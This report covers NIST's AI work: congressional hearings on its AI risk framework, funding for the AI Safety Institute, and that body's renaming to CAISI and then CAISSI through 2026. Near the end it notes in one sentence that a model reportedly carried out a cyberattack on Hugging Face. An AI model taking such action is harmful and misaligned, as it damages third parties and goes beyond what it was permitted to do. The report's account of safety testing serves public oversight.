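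Locascio was less forthcoming about ChatGPT, by then the best-known generative AI product. Jim Baird, an Indiana Republican, asked how accurate its answers were and how it affected intellectual property. She said that she could not speak to its accuracy, that NIST was not specifically involved with it, and that she could vouch only for data NIST itself supplied. She did not address intellectual property. Declining to guess was reasonable for the head of a measurement agency, but it left the committee without a technical assessment of ChatGPT.

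McClellan asked how NIST would help developers avoid "garbage in, garbage out", where biased data leads to biased results. Locascio said the framework was unlike anything NIST had produced before because it covered the effect on people as well as technical qualities such as accuracy. She said NIST would help organizations learn to measure bias in their own systems.

Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican, asked how the United States should respond to the European Union's AI Act, which was then moving toward adoption. Unlike NIST's approach, the Act makes risk management a legal obligation for developers of high-risk systems, a category that includes many recruitment tools. Locascio described cooperation through the US-EU Trade and Technology Council and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, but offered no policy beyond harmonizing with other countries. By October, American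 and European experts had agreed on a list of 65 key terms, Tabassi reported. Shared terms make it easier for a company to reuse the same tests in both markets, but they do not settle what the law should require.

### Is voluntary guidance enough?

Lofgren feared that voluntary guardrails would be "too little too late", mainly because industry was moving faster than anyone had expected. She called voluntary standards "critical" for testing AI systems and reducing their risks, but doubted that they would be sufficient.

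The case for voluntary guidance is that companies share more knowledge with an agency that cannot punish them, and that NIST can revise guidance more quickly than Congress can amend a law. NIST also has past successes. Tabassi cited its Text Retrieval Conference, where developers test search technology on shared collections of documents. A 2010 NIST study estimated that without the conference, Americans would have spent 3.5 billion more hours using search engines between 1999 and 2009. At Locascio's hearing, Brandon Williams, a New York Republican who had worked in the technology industry, said an industrial group he belonged to had based its security standard on a NIST framework.

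In those cases, however, companies stood to gain from doing what NIST encouraged. Better search attracts users, and a company that neglects security may suffer an attack. An unfair hiring tool mostly hurts the applicants it rejects, who may never learn why, so the company has less reason to look for the problem.

At the same hearing, Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, cited an inspector general's report on login.gov, the government's shared sign-in service. The report found that the agency running it had misled other agencies by not telling them that the service fell short of NIST's guidelines on digital identity. "We don't audit other agencies," Locascio said. If nobody checks, private companies could likewise misstate their compliance with the AI RMF.

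The testimony contains little firm evidence on how many organizations use the framework. Locascio told Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, that industry had already adopted it. Later in the hearing, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, asked whether federal agencies had adopted it too, and she replied that she did not know how far either agencies or industry had done so. The second answer is more credible because it was more specific and did not make her agency look good. Lieu also asked why OMB was writing its own AI guidance for agencies when it could tell them to use NIST's, and she could not explain why.

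In October, Tabassi wrote that public and private organizations in the United States and abroad were adopting the AI RMF or incorporating it into their practices, but her source was a page on NIST's website. Locascio had also noted that the National AI Advisory Committee recommended wider use of the framework. That endorsement is not fully independent, since the Secretary of Commerce appointed the committee's members and NIST provides its staff. None of these statements shows whether the organizations using the framework test their systems or only mention it in a policy document.

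Lawmakers can give the guidance more force. Under a Texas law passed in 2025, companies that discover their own violations have a defense if they otherwise substantially comply with NIST's generative AI profile or a similar framework. This gives businesses a reason to follow the guidance and keep records showing that they did, though it does not specify how much bias or error is too much.

In 2023, Tabassi expected the AI RMF to change as knowledge and practice developed. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the next administration called on NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those edits could leave the four functions largely intact, but they would change some of the framework's advice. For example, under the govern function, NIST advises organizations to prioritize diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility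 in handling AI risks, partly because a more varied team is more likely to notice whom a system could harm.

The plan also complicates Locascio's argument about China. She had urged the United States and its partners to put "our values" into global AI standards, but little more than two years later a new administration wanted to remove some of the values in NIST's own framework. Other countries have less reason to build on an American text if its contents depend on who won the last election. The plan set no deadline for the revision.

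## The AI Safety Institute and the money for NIST's AI work

At Locascio's budget hearing in May 2023, Suzanne Bonamici pointed out that the administration wanted an extra $20 million for NIST's cybersecurity work but only $5 million more for AI. Given the "alarm bells in the industry", she asked, "what message does that send?" Locascio did not answer that question, but said NIST would keep the money "very, very tightly focused" on the AI RMF and the risks of generative AI.

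The sum was small even for NIST. According to the House Science Committee's record, Locascio asked that day for $68.7 million for new research programs across the agency and over $100 million more for a network of centers that advise small manufacturers. Lofgren said in her prepared statement that NIST had led the work on the AI RMF "with limited resources and only a handful of staff".

A year later, Locascio asked for an increase in AI funding more than eight times as large. The White House had greatly expanded NIST's responsibilities in the meantime.

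### An institute before a budget

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave NIST several new responsibilities and short deadlines. Two days later, his administration announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI). Only Congress can fund an agency's work, and the fiscal year had already begun, so NIST started setting up the institute before Congress had given it any money for the purpose.

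The annual spending bill that Congress passed in March 2024 gave NIST "up to $10 million" to establish the institute. Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding* called the sum a "down payment". A bipartisan group of lawmakers had wanted $10 million on top of NIST's other funding. Instead, the money came out of NIST's ordinary appropriation, according to FedScoop's *NSF, NIST appropriations cuts met with disappointment as Biden seeks increases*. A Democratic aide on the House Science Committee warned that other research might lose money as a result.

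In December 2023, Lucas, Lofgren and four colleagues wrote to Locascio about NIST's plans to fund AI safety research at outside organizations through the AI Safety Institute. They complained that NIST had not made clear how it would choose the recipients, and they doubted the quality of much of the research in the field.

Lucas later asked why the institute had not published its vision document until May 21, 2024, the day before Locascio's next hearing. NIST answered that the institute's director had started only about three months before publication and had needed time to build a team and consult people. The document came out more than six months after the institute was announced.

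### Risks from systems that work

In its written answers after the May 2024 hearing, NIST said the institute would run a pilot program to test the most advanced models before companies released them. It would also write voluntary guidelines on governing those models and develop new methods for testing what they could do, what risks they posed and how well their safeguards worked. NIST listed these areas of risk:

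- **Cyber operations**, such as helping someone break into a computer network.
- **Synthetic content**, meaning text, images, audio or video that AI has generated.
- **Tool use**, when a model operates other software instead of only answering questions.
- **Harm to individuals and communities.**
- **Chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological development**, such as helping someone make a weapon.

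Parts of this list were familiar to Congress. Cantwell had asked Copan about fake videos in 2020, and Romine and Tabassi had both testified about harm to particular groups. But most of their evidence concerned systems that treated people unfairly or made mistakes, such as a face recognition algorithm matching the wrong person. A model that explains how to make a nerve agent is most dangerous when its instructions are correct, so better performance can increase the risk.

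This also makes testing harder. In a face recognition test, NIST knows which photographs show the same person and can count the errors. To find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack, testers have to try to get that help from it. If they fail, the model may lack the ability, or they may not have tried hard enough. A pre-release test is also of little use if the company launches the model before the testers finish.

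At the May 2024 hearing, Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, criticized "ambiguities in the scope and direction" of the institute's work and worried that it would concentrate on existential threats at the expense of "concrete tangible harms confronting us right now", according to FedScoop's *NIST would ‘have to consider’ workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through* (2024). Locascio replied that the institute would focus on "safety science" and test large language models, and promised that everything it did would be based on science.

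Her answer did not settle the matter, because scientific methods can be applied to either kind of harm. NIST's written list gave Foushee some reassurance by including harm to individuals and communities, but it did not show how the institute would divide its money between work on those harms and work on weapons or cyberattacks.

### The case for $50 million

For fiscal year 2025, the administration asked for $50 million for this work. NIST told Lucas in a written answer that $40.1 million would go to the institute and $9.9 million would expand AI work in NIST's laboratories. It also said the request was an increase of $41.7 million, which implies a base of about $8.3 million.

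The request for all of NIST was about $1.5 billion, so AI would have received just over 3 percent. In her written statement for the hearing, *Examining NIST's Priorities for 2025 and Beyond*, Locascio asked for $178.3 million, more than three times the AI request, to modernize one building used for radiation measurements.

NIST argued that foreign governments and private companies were investing billions of dollars in ever more advanced models, and that the U.S. government needed its own experts, data and test facilities to judge the benefits and risks of those models. NIST said that with more money, the institute could turn its pilot into a dependable testing operation.

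Locascio told the committee that NIST was spending $6 million on the institute, in addition to its laboratory AI research. Nextgov's *NIST’s emerging tech work will be ‘very difficult’ without sustained funding* (2024) quotes her as saying it would be "very, very tough moving forward" without more money. Bonamici and Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, asked how the institute would shrink if its funding stayed low. Locascio said it would struggle to keep writing guidelines, evaluating models and doing research, but she did not say which of these it would drop first.

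She made a stronger case for more money than for the amount requested. Lucas had asked NIST to explain the "$50 million price tag", and NIST replied mainly with a list of the work, without estimating how many experts the institute needed or what it cost to test a model. The comparison with $6 million is more informative than her support for the figure, because she was bound to defend the President's request. NIST was asking for nearly seven times what it was then spending on the institute, so without the increase Congress could expect only a small part of the program it had been promised.

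### Cuts to the rest of NIST

Locascio asked for this money just after Congress cut NIST's budget. The size of the cut depends on how one counts earmarks, money that members of Congress direct to particular projects, often in their own states or districts. Axios' *Congress stuffs NIST's budget with hundreds of millions in earmarks* (2024) counted $303 million in earmarks, about a fifth of NIST's total budget.

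| What is counted | Fiscal year 2024 | Change from fiscal year 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All of NIST, with earmarks | $1.46 billion | Down 10 to 12 percent |
| Main research account, without earmarks | $857 million | Down $33 million, or about 4 percent |
| Main research account, with earmarks | About $1.08 billion | Up |

*Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement for Hearing on NIST's Priorities* (Lofgren, 2024) called the reduction "a devastating 10 percent cut", while FedScoop put it at nearly 12 percent. A Senate Republican aide told FedScoop that the research account had received a large increase the year before and was still above its 2022 level. The $33 million figure, which NIST used in its written answers, is the most useful for NIST's own research because NIST cannot spend an earmark for a university laboratory on its own scientists.

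Even a 4 percent cut was hard to absorb because the fiscal year was almost half over when Congress passed the bill. NIST had to find the savings in money it had not yet committed, mainly grants, contracts and travel. About $12.3 million of the savings came from grants and similar awards. NIST withdrew the last $3.8 million it had planned to give a forensic science center led by Iowa State University. Taylor (2024) reported in *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* that NIST had also frozen hiring and reduced its number of students and postdoctoral researchers. Locascio said the agency had paused work on standards for electric vehicles and on new clinical and biological standards.

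Lofgren asked whether NIST would lose staff under a further 6 percent cut that Republicans on the House Appropriations Committee had proposed. "Yes, we will have to consider that," Locascio said. The committee's report on its bill describes a smaller cut of $45 million, about 3 percent, and an increase for NIST's research account. But the bill was $83.5 million, or nearly 6 percent, below the President's request.

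NIST also needed money for its buildings. A study by the National Academies, which advise the government on science, found that about 63 percent of NIST's research facilities did not meet federal standards for acceptable building conditions. Roof leaks had destroyed microscopes worth millions of dollars, and power failures had damaged equipment in Boulder, Colorado. NIST estimated its deferred maintenance at over $1.1 billion. The administration requested $311.5 million for facilities in fiscal year 2025, more than six times what it requested for AI.

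In *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas*, Lucas (2024) worried that the executive order would draw NIST away from its core programs. He praised NIST's expertise in AI but said its resources were "spread exceptionally thin", and he did not want staff to rush the work to meet the White House's deadlines. Locascio assured him that NIST was "on target to meet all" of the deadlines.

Lucas had reason to worry, because the institute's money came from the same account as NIST's other research. Even the $6 million Locascio mentioned equaled almost a fifth of the $33 million cut. But most of the pressure on that research came from the smaller appropriation. One of the clearest cases of core work falling behind, a backlog of more than 6,000 entries in NIST's National Vulnerability Database, had little to do with AI. Organizations around the world use the database to find and fix security flaws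 in software. NIST made up to $8.5 million a year available to clear the backlog, more than it was spending on the institute.

To provide that money, NIST also scaled back its testing of government identity cards, limited grants to universities and sent fewer people to some in-person standards meetings. NIST did not say which meetings its staff would miss, but Locascio had urged other Americans to take up this kind of participation a year earlier.

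Congress did not provide the increase she wanted. The institute received $10 million in fiscal year 2025, a quarter of what the administration had requested, and $10 million again in fiscal year 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026).

### A new name and a series of directors

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He made it the industry's main point of contact in government for voluntary testing and told it to examine foreign AI systems as well as American ones. CSIS's *AI Safety Institute Rebrand, Congressional Hearing on Export Controls* called the change a rebrand.

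The new center was much like the AI Safety Institute. It was still at NIST, still could not compel companies to do anything, and still studied cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. But the emphasis changed. Lutnick presented the center as a way to help American companies innovate and to resist burdensome regulation abroad, while the Biden administration had talked more about protecting the public.

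NIST had no permanent director for more than a year. Trump chose Arvind Raman, dean of engineering at Purdue University, who had his nomination hearing in March 2026. The Senate confirmed him on May 18, according to WBIW's *Raman confirmed as U.S. undersecretary of commerce for standards and technology* (2026). NIST (2026) announced him as its 18th director in July.

CAISI's own leadership was less stable. In April 2026, the government hired a director and fired them within days. On July 21, *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump's AI safety chief* (Mullick, 2026) reported that the next director, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months and that Raman had taken over the center in addition to running NIST. Raman was then responsible for testing some of the world's most powerful AI systems, as well as for NIST's other laboratories, its semiconductor programs and its failing buildings.

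### Who will pay for testing?

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, testified before the House Science Committee the day after news of Fall's resignation broke. OpenAI had just disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. The attack combined two of the risks on NIST's 2024 list, cyber operations and tool use.

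Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, asked whether CAISI had enough resources. Kratsios, the President's science adviser, replied, "I think CAISI can certainly benefit from more resources," but did not commit the administration to any particular amount. He said that people who can test advanced models could earn far more in the private sector, so the center needed to attract them for temporary "tours of duty". Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported that Kratsios also said overall federal research funding would decline in 2027.

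Obernolte sponsored H.R. 9363, a bill to establish CAISI in law so that a later administration could not abolish it without Congress. He had announced his plan for such a law at an earlier hearing with Kratsios in January 2026, AIP reported. In 2024, the committee had approved a bill to establish a similar center, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*.

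The committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously on June 25, 2026. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal year 2027 to 2032 and rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit on how many technical experts the center could hire. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who now chaired the committee, supported an increase but did not want to endanger the bill over money. Lofgren said she would have voted for the $100 million.

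So both parties broadly accepted the argument Locascio had made two years earlier, and Obernolte's figure was two and a half times what she had requested for the institute. But an authorization only permits spending; Congress must provide the money in a separate bill. The CHIPS and Science Act had authorized $1.65 billion for NIST in fiscal year 2024, almost $200 million more than NIST received. After the committee's vote, H.R. 9363 still had to pass the full House and the Senate. Obernolte was also working on a broader draft that would combine CAISI's legal status with limits on state AI laws, which were much more divisive.

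By November 2026 the center had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It still had no permanent leader, and its $10 million budget was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Two former officials said the government had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials would alter or suppress findings to please the AI industry, while others thought closer ties to the President might bring the center more attention and money.

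The center had also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. This differed sharply from NIST's work on face recognition, where Romine had said that publishing the data was the best NIST could do. Some results about weapons or cyberattacks may be too dangerous to release in full. But if the center publishes nothing, buyers and lawmakers cannot use its tests to pressure a developer or tell whether political interference has changed the findings.

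Congress has not yet settled the center's budget for fiscal year 2027. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST in general terms. Lawmakers have until December 11, 2026, to agree on government funding.
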